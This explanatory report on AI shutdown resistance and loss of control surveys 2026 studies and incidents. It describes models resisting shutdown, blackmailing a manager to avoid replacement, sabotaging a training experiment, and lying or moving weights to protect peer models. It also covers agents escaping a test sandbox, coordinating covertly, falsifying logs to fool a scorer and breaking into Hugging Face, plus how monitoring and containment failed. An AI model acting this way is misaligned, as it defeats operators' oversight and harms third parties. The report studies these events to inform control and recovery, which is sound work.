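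A member of the Palisade team replied that the two groups mostly agree. He said Palisade had never claimed that models resist because they want to survive, and that it also thinks a drive to complete tasks explains much of the behaviour. But some models still resisted when given Palisade's own instruction that shutdown took priority. He added that researchers can probably find some wording that removes any particular bad behaviour, so it matters how hard they had to look to find the behaviour in the first place. Palisade found the resistance on roughly its second attempt.

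A test of 1,000 runs can miss a low failure rate. If the true rate were 0.3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. At that rate, a company that stopped 10,000 agents a day would have about 30 daily failures. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they don't rule out a mild preference for survival.

People also disagree about whether a model's motive for resisting shutdown matters. One commenter on their post argues that a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is doing exactly what the theory of AI takeover predicts. Omohundro's chess robot also had no survival instinct, and would resist shutdown only so that it could keep playing chess. One of the researchers replies that a goal written into the prompt is much less worrying than one the model has in every context, because the operator can override the prompted goal by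 adding a sentence to the prompt.

This answer seems right for an operator who has thought of the conflict beforehand. But the operator has to write that sentence before the emergency, for an agent that may meet situations nobody expected. The two researchers say it's hard to be sure that instructions cover every case.

### Threats of replacement

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, giving them access to email and sensitive data. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from emails that a manager planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Models from multiple developers blackmailed him in some runs, threatening to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*). Anthropic said that it had not seen such behaviour in actual use of Claude.

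One version of this test is probably the best evidence for self-preservation. Anthropic removed each model's explicit goal and told it that its replacement would have the same priorities, so the shutdown no longer threatened any task. Most models still blackmailed the manager. Some reasoned that self-preservation was critical, while others doubted that the new model really had the same priorities. Anthropic suspected that the blackmail came from a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

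A later Google DeepMind study found instead that blackmail and similar behaviour came largely from prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without such language, the risk fell to almost nothing, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. The DeepMind team also noted that businesses almost never write prompts like that. This finding is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's version without a goal. A scenario that gives the model a secret and a deadline may itself suggest blackmail, even when the prompt doesn't include a goal.

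The original blackmail results are now mainly of historical interest. According to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in those tests. The researchers' newer tests found other ways in which models work against an operator's decision. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a training experiment and secretly made it ineffective in 11 of 20 runs. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 intervened secretly, in a single run. The models were sabotaging an experiment rather than resisting their own shutdown, and the researchers had deliberately searched for scenarios that would produce this behaviour. Twenty runs without sabotage are only weak evidence that a model won't do this, because a model that sabotaged the experiment 10% of the time would have about a 12% chance of producing them.

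### Models that protect other models

In 2026 Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at the University of California tested whether models would interfere with another model's shutdown. A "critic" model at a fictional company had to grade a second model's work or manage the files that held the second model's weights. If the critic did its job honestly, the second model would be shut down. The researchers counted four kinds of interference: giving false grades, tampering with the shutdown mechanism, behaving honestly only when observed, and moving the weights to another server.

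All seven models did some of this, although nobody had asked them to protect anything. In 99.7% of runs, according to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with, and Gemini 3 Pro moved the other model's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly and refused the task. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of runs when another model was present and in 1% when it was alone. Song told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the importance of the task, so DeepMind's explanation for blackmail doesn't obviously apply.

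The exact figures should be treated with caution. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, confirmed that critics favour other models, and more so when the two have worked well together. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, but those for Gemini 3 Flash, the source of the 99.7%, differed by more than 20 points. The original team also got different results when it reran that model with the same set-up. One study ran each combination of model, scenario and relationship 50 times and the other 100 times, but the replication's text and table are inconsistent about which study used which number.

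The replication also replaced the second model with a human employee who would be fired for a low grade. Four models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, which makes solidarity among AI systems an unlikely explanation. A model may have learned from human writing, or from training meant to make it harmless, not to get a good colleague fired. Whatever the reason, a company that uses one model to decide when to stop another can't rely on it to report honestly.

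In a study by researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, AI agents assigned to shut down another system also tried to prevent its shutdown in 38.3% of cases, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. They did so more often when the shutdown seemed more final. Gemini showed no such pattern when threatened with being wiped in the maths test, though its instructions in that test were much clearer.

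### Orders that a model can verify

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) provides the broadest current figures. The researchers took recordings of AI agents at work, inserted an order to stop and asked a model to continue from there. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from its operator. The researchers counted it as disobeying if it postponed, refused or proposed more work.

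The researchers tested seven models on 50 items from each of three collections: software bugs (SWE-bench), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and recorded sessions with real developers (SWE-chat). They tried six wordings of the order to stop at ten points in each item, for a total of 63,000 tests. They also ran a smaller set without signatures, and another in which they planted a false order in a file that the model read during its task. The model should have ignored the false order and kept working.

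| Model | Disobeyed: bugs | Disobeyed: command-line tasks | Disobeyed: developer sessions | Disobeyed with no signature: command-line tasks | Obeyed a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
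| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 almost never disobeyed a shutdown order when a signature let it check that the order was real, but on command-line tasks it ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned orders. It also ignored 31 of the 32 false orders, which makes its disobedience look less like resistance to being shut down. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most orders, real or false, so anyone able to slip a sentence into its files could probably halt it. The signed orders also told models exactly how to stop, and these clearer instructions may account for part of the improvement in obedience.

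Some models checked the signature on the shutdown order, received confirmation and carried on, so doubt about who sent the order doesn't explain every case. These cases made up less than 1% of all responses in each collection. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished a repair but not handed it in. Kimi also received a warning that it had used 95% of its computing budget, along with an order to stop immediately, and took this as a reason to hurry.

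In the signed tests, models disobeyed least when told that the team had cancelled the task and would not use their changes. This was the only one of the six wordings that contained no order to stop. The result would fit disobedience aimed at finishing the task, since there was no longer anything to finish, but disobedience aimed at survival would give no reason for this notice to have a different effect. In the unsigned tests, however, models disobeyed least when the message was an emergency halt from a human overseer, so the pattern isn't consistent.

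Some of the disobedience was apparently accidental. In the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone in 18.5% of the disobedient responses that the researchers classified by reason.

Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, recently found a much higher rate for one of these models. DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote its shutdown program in 40% of relevant tests without added guardrails, according to *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026). DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but Concordia says the company could not change the findings. The gap between 40% and the 1.7% to 8.5% in the table is probably mostly due to differences between the tests, though the two teams may also have used different versions of the model. A single "shutdown resistance rate" therefore means very little without a description of the model's task and instructions.

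### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual because it expects someone to be watching. It may also behave worse, as Gemini seems to have done when it took the shutdown for a puzzle. Raising the published rates is therefore not enough to correct them.

Fangcun's researchers thought that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash often recognised their tests, according to the Israeli news site ynet. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length, according to Forkast. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted secretly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. There were too few runs to show whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour.

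Biyani and colleagues tried to make their tests more realistic by using the recorded developer sessions. Two other models judged how likely each transcript was to be a test. They gave the developer sessions an average score of 0.79, close to the 0.81 they gave transcripts from real use, while both benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher. The overall disobedience rate was 1.4% in the developer sessions, compared with 0.8% and 3.6% on the two benchmarks. These results show no sign that models obey only when a test is obvious, but the three collections differ in other ways, and the judges' scores may not reflect how likely the tested models thought it was that they were being tested.

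This study did not include GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Transformer reports that OpenAI also concedes that if Astra secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it". This limits how much reassurance good results on the newest models can provide.

### Trying to continue and being able to

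In the maths tests, a model could interfere with its shutdown because the researchers had given it access to the program that controlled the shutdown. Biyani and colleagues' models had even less power, since they could only reply to a message and the researchers blocked any further work they proposed. These experiments measure whether a model will try to keep going, not whether it can prevent an operator who controls the machines from shutting it down.

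A model that interferes with shutdown 40% of the time in a test may still be easy to switch off. OpenAI's Control Room, for example, can shut down a research job without the job's cooperation, so the job would have no way to postpone it. Concordia also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro had only limited ability to copy itself or deceive people, ynet reports.

The rates matter more for an operator without such a switch. If the freight company can stop its booking agent only by sending it a message, shutdown depends on the agent obeying. A failure rate of a few per cent would be poor for any emergency control.

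Thorstad gives further reasons not to infer a catastrophe from Palisade's results. Nothing terrible would have happened if the models had kept working on their maths problems, the experiment used one kind of task, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4. The last two points have weakened since he wrote in June 2026, because later studies found interference in other models and other tasks. The first still holds, because a model that ignores a shutdown order to finish a bug fix might well obey one that would prevent a disaster.

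The tests could also miss the most dangerous behaviour. They give a model a task and check whether it protects that task, so they reveal little about goals it might have acquired in training. Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent which manipulated its operator into never ordering a shutdown would get a perfect score in their study. Evidence from outside tests is even more limited. An internal OpenAI model that learned it would be shut down considered arranging its own restart and then dropped the idea, according to 凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026).

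## Do operators notice and act in time?

A model that obeys every order to stop can still do damage until someone gives the order. In the best-documented case, OpenAI took 23 days from the first alert to begin containing agents that were breaking out of a test. Once staff decided to stop the agents, doing so took hours. In the other incidents of 2026, people also had more trouble noticing the problem, or getting an order to the agent, than halting a program on a machine they controlled.

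### From the first alert to containment

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they attack software with known flaws. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it ran the test without some of its usual safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents could download software packages from an internal service called Artifactory, and they turned it into a message board. The dates below come mainly from *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

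| Date | Days since first alert | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | 0 | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network | Traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | 8 | Artifactory had crashed overnight, and staff found that agents had administrator access to it | Took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and began a rebuild |
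| 7 July | 10 | The rebuilt service was working | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 8 July | 11 | Agents reached the internet | No action |
| 11–13 July | 14–16 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No action |
| 17 July | 20 | Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | 22 | The monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around Artifactory | Began stopping the test runs |
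| 20 July | 23 | Evidence linked the agents to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face, blocked the test and began containment |

The first warning came before the first alert. Around 26 May, 55 days before containment, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents getting online without permission. But no single run lasted the whole 23 days. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from new runs that OpenAI launched after 7 July, so stopping the June run would not have prevented the attack unless staff had also worked out why the agents were misbehaving.

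The decision on 27 June is the hardest to defend, because the responders already knew that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to move through the network. The activity probably looked harmless because a hacking test naturally sets off hacking alarms. When Artifactory crashed eight days later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

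On 5 and 6 July, staff closed the weaknesses that the agents had used. They then put the same research model back into the same kind of test. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent had reached the internet through a different weakness.

The attack on Hugging Face ended without OpenAI's staff deciding to stop it. A large share of the agents on the message board, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. The outside investigators suspect that an external process killed them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI learned of the breach only about a week later and concludes that the company's monitoring was inadequate.

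On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and created an administrator account. One agent solved its assigned hacking task three minutes before the first stops.

About 281 hours passed between the first internet access on 8 July and the first stops. For the first 276 hours (98%), no alert led anyone at OpenAI to investigate. A faster off switch, even Control Room with its 35-second delay, could therefore have saved at most the last five and a half hours.

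Most of this timeline depends on OpenAI's own account. The outside investigators examined the agents' behaviour, but their agreement with the company excluded the quality of its safeguards and response. The account is fairly unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it easier to believe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

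### What the agents wanted

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

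Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym have never been solved by any model. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary of the investigation that the agents had a general way to produce the expected answers within four hours. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

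This motive fits the theory that a system will overcome obstacles to almost any goal, but it is little evidence that these agents wanted to survive. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own task or end their own run, because the results would help other agents. One agreed to an experiment that required it to accept "permadeath".

Many of the agents also wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part on the grounds that the activity was malicious. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. An operator could have relied very little on these agents to report each other or to stop when they recognised a problem.

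Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. This weakens these findings, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the attack. The researchers did not catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have if it had lied.

### A lower threshold for stopping

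OpenAI's rule is that staff should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In June the default was to continue, and the test kept running because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The company also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors find something worrying in a model's written reasoning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. OpenAI is building a system to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

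If the rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, staff would have had to pause the test by about 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. It's less clear that the rule would have helped on 27 June. The responders investigated that alert and found an explanation, so under the rule they might still have dismissed it within half an hour.

OpenAI is also addressing that mistake more directly by drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate however harmless they seem, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. It is also deciding in advance who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its return. On-call staff would then rely less on their own judgement about whether a strange message board matters.

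OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents stated their plans openly in their written reasoning. But the company made the claim when it already knew what to look for, and an alert only helps if the person who receives it acts on it.

The September incident is better evidence of how much OpenAI improved. The company stopped its agent after two and a half hours online, compared with 281 hours in July, which is more than 100 times faster. But this is only one case, and it was much simpler than July's. Two and a half hours may also still be too slow. In July the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines, so they would have made substantial progress in that time.

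### The other incidents of 2026

Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed its own on 21 July. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 past test runs and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest break-in to April, so Anthropic took 12 to 16 weeks to notice it. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

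Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other about internet access, and each model had been told it had none. The three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and carried on.
- Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but reasoned its way back to believing in a simulation. It published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the package registry's automatic security removed it.
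- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then concluded that the target was real and stopped by itself.

Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that the newest model was the one that stopped, but says that three unplanned incidents in different settings are weak evidence of a trend. The incidents do show that a model sometimes stops on its own judgement before its operator knows anything is wrong, and that operators can't count on this.

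Axios reports, without giving dates, that Meta's models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. In a better-known but much smaller case in February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to ask before acting. It began deleting messages without asking. She used her phone to order it to stop, but it continued, and she "had to RUN" to the computer it was on, according to her post, quoted in PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini*.

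Yue had come to trust the agent after it worked well on a small test inbox, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. She thinks the much larger real inbox made the agent condense its record of the conversation and lose her instruction. Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it tried to delete emails.

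| Incident | Who noticed | How long it took | Whether the stop worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's monitoring tool | OpenAI's alert came 8 days after the first entry | Yes, but finding everything that had to be stopped took until 29 July |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | The order came too late to affect these runs, though one model had stopped itself |
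| Yue's email agent | Yue, who was watching | Almost at once | Not from her phone, but it did at the computer |

Yue noticed fastest because she was watching a single agent work on her own email. Nobody can watch tens of thousands of agents that way, so OpenAI and Anthropic depended on automated monitoring and on somebody taking what it flagged seriously. Yue's messages worked only if the agent obeyed them, whereas she could end the program on the computer without its cooperation.

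### Whether a delay of days is too long

In July, OpenAI arguably never came close to losing control in the narrow sense, because the runs ended when responders ended them. The agents also seem not to have resisted when they lost access elsewhere. After Hugging Face locked them out, one guessed that the service was down for maintenance and decided to wait, and another posted on the message board that a credential no longer worked.

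But the stop was incomplete. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models, but they then found one more version they had missed, which they shut down on 29 July. Ending earlier runs also had not removed material their agents left behind, and on 19 July agents in a separate run used it to regain administrator access to Artifactory.

The opposite reading is that a more capable system would have used those days to copy itself somewhere its operators could not stop it. Copying a one-terabyte model takes 22 hours by the earlier calculation, so 281 hours would have been enough for 12 copies. The July agents made no copies of themselves, but a system that tried to escape and had somewhere to run a copy would have had plenty of time.

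Such a system might also be harder to notice. The agents were noticed because they scanned a network, overloaded a service until it crashed and made unusual requests, all of which a careful intruder would try to avoid. They also tried to falsify the records of their actions to deceive the scorer but not, as far as the investigators could tell, to deceive people. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all apparently small experiments. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received.

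*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning that might be the last. That seems too pessimistic if it means the next system will be able to hide completely, because OpenAI caught its September agent within hours. It is more convincing as a warning about relying on AI systems to make mistakes. In July, nobody stopped a system that was not aiming to escape for 11 days after it got online, and its operator noticed the attack only after it had ended.

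OpenAI is adding automated probes that check whether its controls detect trouble. These might have exposed the gap in monitoring after 8 July, but they would not have changed the decision on 27 June, when the alarm worked and people chose to let the test continue. To find out whether staff would choose differently now, the company would have to send them ambiguous alerts without warning and see whether staff interrupt research that their colleagues want to finish.

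## Can control be regained once it is lost?

OpenAI and Hugging Face both regained control of their systems in July 2026, although OpenAI's first attempt failed. Their experience suggests that an operator can recover if it can reach every running copy of the AI system and has an earlier version it can trust. Recovery is much less certain once copies of the weights are on machines the operator can't reach.

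### The order of recovery

Recovery takes five steps, and the order matters.

| Step | What the operator does | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Finds out what is misbehaving and where it is running | Staff halt one copy and miss another |
| Contain | Cuts the system off from networks, accounts and money | The damage grows while staff investigate |
| Remove the cause | Closes the way in, or corrects whatever made the system misbehave | The trouble returns after the restart |
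| Restore | Loads an earlier version that it can show to be sound | The fault comes back with the backup |
| Reconnect | Returns access a little at a time and watches what happens | An earlier mistake affects everything at once |

Suppose a criminal emails hidden instructions to the freight company's booking agent, and the agent starts paying a haulier that doesn't exist. Staff halt the agent, restore Friday's version and restart it. The email is still in the inbox, so the agent reads it again and makes another payment. The backup was sound, but restoring it didn't stop the payments because the cause was outside the agent.

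OpenAI made a similar mistake on a larger scale when it rebuilt Artifactory, the service its agents had taken over, and then resumed testing the same research model. OpenAI's timeline shows that agents got back onto the internet and rebuilt their message board inside the new Artifactory. Staff had fixed the known weaknesses, but they were still running a very persistent model on tasks that were probably impossible, which had led the agents to look for weaknesses.

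Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat "essentially resets the clock". The second attempt may even be harder than the first if the system kept some record of what the operator had tried.

An operator losing money every hour will be tempted to skip ahead anyway. As a compromise, Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" and keeping them there until staff have confirmed that the threat is gone. For example, the booking agent could spend a week drafting payments that only a person could send.

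### Backups that an operator can trust

Staff can't rely on a compromised system to check its own backups. The usual check uses a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one weight in a model produces a different hash. Staff calculate the hash when they make the backup and again before they restore it. If the two match, the file almost certainly hasn't changed since the backup.

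This check fails if an intruder can change both the file and the recorded hash, which may be easy if they are on the same cluster. A compromised server could also display the expected hash regardless of what the file contained. The operator therefore needs to keep the record somewhere else, perhaps on a printed sheet in a safe, and calculate the new hash on a machine the intruder could not have touched.

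A matching hash shows that the backup hasn't changed, but not that the model was sound when staff saved it. If someone had already trained a secret loyalty into the model, the hash will still match, and restoring the backup will bring the loyalty back.

Staff therefore also have to estimate when the trouble began. If it is equally likely to have begun on any of the last 20 days, a ten-day-old backup has about a 50% chance of predating the trouble, and restoring that backup loses ten days of records. A 20-day-old backup is safer, but restoring it loses twice as much.

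An operator can reduce this trade-off by restoring different parts from different dates. Weights rarely change, so staff might restore them from an old copy and the customer records from last night's. But they have to be sure that the fault isn't in the records, as it was in the freight company's inbox.

### How Hugging Face rebuilt its systems

Hugging Face detected and contained the July break-in before OpenAI contacted it, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, so Hugging Face could not stop them. Instead, it had to remove them from its own systems and block their way back in.

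Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had closed the flaws in its dataset processing that let the agents in, removed their foothold from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised servers. It had also replaced the affected credentials and begun replacing others as a precaution. A stolen password has to be replaced because it still works after a system is restored from a backup.

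The company did not say how long the rebuilding took. The last action it recovered from the agents' logs was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, so it finished the listed repairs within about three days of that. Replacing the remaining credentials took longer.

Staff rebuilt roughly a third of the company's infrastructure from clean images, which are trusted copies of a server's software. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, explains why in an article for the security training organisation SANS. The agents had scattered benchmark code around the servers, and staff couldn't distinguish it from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence), so they replaced the servers. The agents had also left thousands of lines of invented log text, so even a careful reconstruction of what they did to each server might have been partly fictional.

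Replacing the servers was probably the right choice. Inspecting a server takes a long time, and one mistake could leave an intruder in place, whereas replacing it takes a fairly predictable amount of work. However, replacement works only if staff know how the intruder got in, because otherwise the new servers will have the same flaw. The images used to build the new servers must also be sound.

The server images were a concern because the agents had moved into the systems that Hugging Face uses to manage its source code. Hugging Face said it had checked its server images and published software packages and found them clean, but it did not explain how it had checked them. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents may have had the access to create an unauthorised package even if none was found.

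Some of the best evidence came from outside Hugging Face. While fighting off the intrusion, the company's staff retrieved logs from another organisation's computer that the agents had used as a base. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. Staff checked these actions against Hugging Face's own logs, and agreement between two sets of logs is stronger evidence than either set alone. But the agents also had full control of the outside computer, so its logs were not completely independent, and the timeline includes only the actions that staff managed to recover.

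OpenAI had a fuller record, but Hugging Face finished the listed repairs four days before OpenAI told it whose agents were involved. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* points out that victims of an outside agent see only what their own systems recorded, and may have to rebuild before the AI company gives them its account.

The analysis also nearly stalled because safeguards on commercial AI models blocked requests to examine the attack. The safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai has published, and ran it on their own servers. Hugging Face estimates that using AI cut the analysis from days to hours. An operator whose recovery plan depends on another company's model should therefore check beforehand that the model will do the work.

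The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) credits the recovery to replacing credentials in bulk, analysing the logs with AI and using "immutable infrastructure", meaning servers that staff replace rather than repair. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) also recommends that companies fit their riskiest agents with an independent emergency shutdown within a week and test a rapid recovery from trusted images within a month.

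Hugging Face had an easier recovery than some operators would. It had clean images of the ordinary servers it was restoring, whereas an operator whose model has been tampered with also needs an untampered copy of the weights. The agents made little effort to return after Hugging Face locked them out.

### Circuit breakers and escalating measures

Gruetzemacher's framework covers much larger emergencies, in which regaining control would require extreme sacrifices. The recommended response depends on whether the AI system is working against the people trying to contain it.

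When control is lost by accident, nothing is trying to stop people from regaining it. For example, trading agents at several banks might react to each other faster than anyone can follow. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, which disconnect the systems from each other so that people can investigate and then reconnect them. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when a measurement leaves its safe range. If the breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

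In adversarial loss of control, a system adapts to whatever responders do. Gruetzemacher recommends that responders escalate in deliberate steps, each needing approval from a higher authority, and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

| What containment requires | Accidental loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting one data centre at most | Automatic shutdown, isolation, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, targeted isolation, AI systems used as a countermeasure |
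| Restricting infrastructure that many people use | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency limits on computing | Cutting networks, denying the system computing power, an international response |
| Shutting down critical infrastructure widely | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separating infrastructure across borders | Shutting down electricity and production |

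Automatic breakers are generally unsuited to the most severe measures because of false alarms. Suppose a breaker had a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of shutting down a national grid by mistake. Over ten years, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown would be 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 31%. Gruetzemacher allows exceptions, with extreme thresholds, for cases where people may be unable to act at all.

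The hardest part of using this framework may be deciding which kind of emergency it is. In early July, OpenAI's staff responded much as they would to a tripped breaker. That would have been reasonable if the agents had found a gap by accident, but the agents were looking for a way out. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that some cases overlap. An operator that can't tell which kind it faces should probably start by assuming that the system will adapt, because lifting containment too late usually does less harm than lifting it too early.

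The framework also counts gradual dependence on AI as accidental loss. Circuit breakers don't suit this kind of loss very well because they are triggered by sudden events. A breaker could disconnect the freight company's agent, but doing so wouldn't bring back the dispatchers who used to do the work.

Governments would have to agree on when to use any of these measures. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and found that AI companies' safety frameworks differed in how a risk should be escalated. Their definition of loss of control is wider than Gruetzemacher's, because it requires only that human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous system and that the consequences could be catastrophic.

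Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider requiring incident reports. They want containment measures to be fast and flexible. They consider ordinary security tools such as firewalls essential but possibly not enough, and warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is the kind of threshold they found missing, but it applies within one company and does not cover when to call in a government.

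### Last resorts against an AI spread across the world

If an AI system were running in many countries on machines that nobody could list, responders might have to attack the infrastructure it runs on. In 2025, RAND's Michael Vermeer examined three options: using other AI systems against it, shutting down the internet, and setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse.

Gruetzemacher describes two forms the first option could take. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for the rogue system and delete it. "Digital vermin" would spread quickly through computers and compete with the rogue system for resources, which might weaken it or reveal its location. Vermeer is unsure whether the vermin could compete effectively.

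Gruetzemacher notes that a hunter/killer would probably need to be as unconstrained as the system it was hunting. Responders would then have two systems they might be unable to stop. He also thinks both forms would be more useful for clearing up after containment than for containing the system, because they don't immediately cut off anything it needs.

Vermeer considers a complete shutdown of the global internet particularly difficult. A partial shutdown would be easier and could still disrupt the system, but copies would probably keep spreading wherever the internet stayed up. The shutdown would also cut off responders, who need to communicate with each other. Rogers had this problem during its 2022 outage, when its staff were relying on the company's own phones.

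A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics and power grids over a very large area. Gruetzemacher mentions this as one possible way to shut down power and production on a wide scale, which falls in his most severe category of measures. He expects such measures to disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, and would reserve them for cases where humanity is about to be completely disempowered.

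Even an electromagnetic pulse might not remove the system. A pulse over one continent would leave data centres on the others running, and a disk in a shielded room could survive directly below it. The pulse would also destroy equipment that people needed for the recovery.

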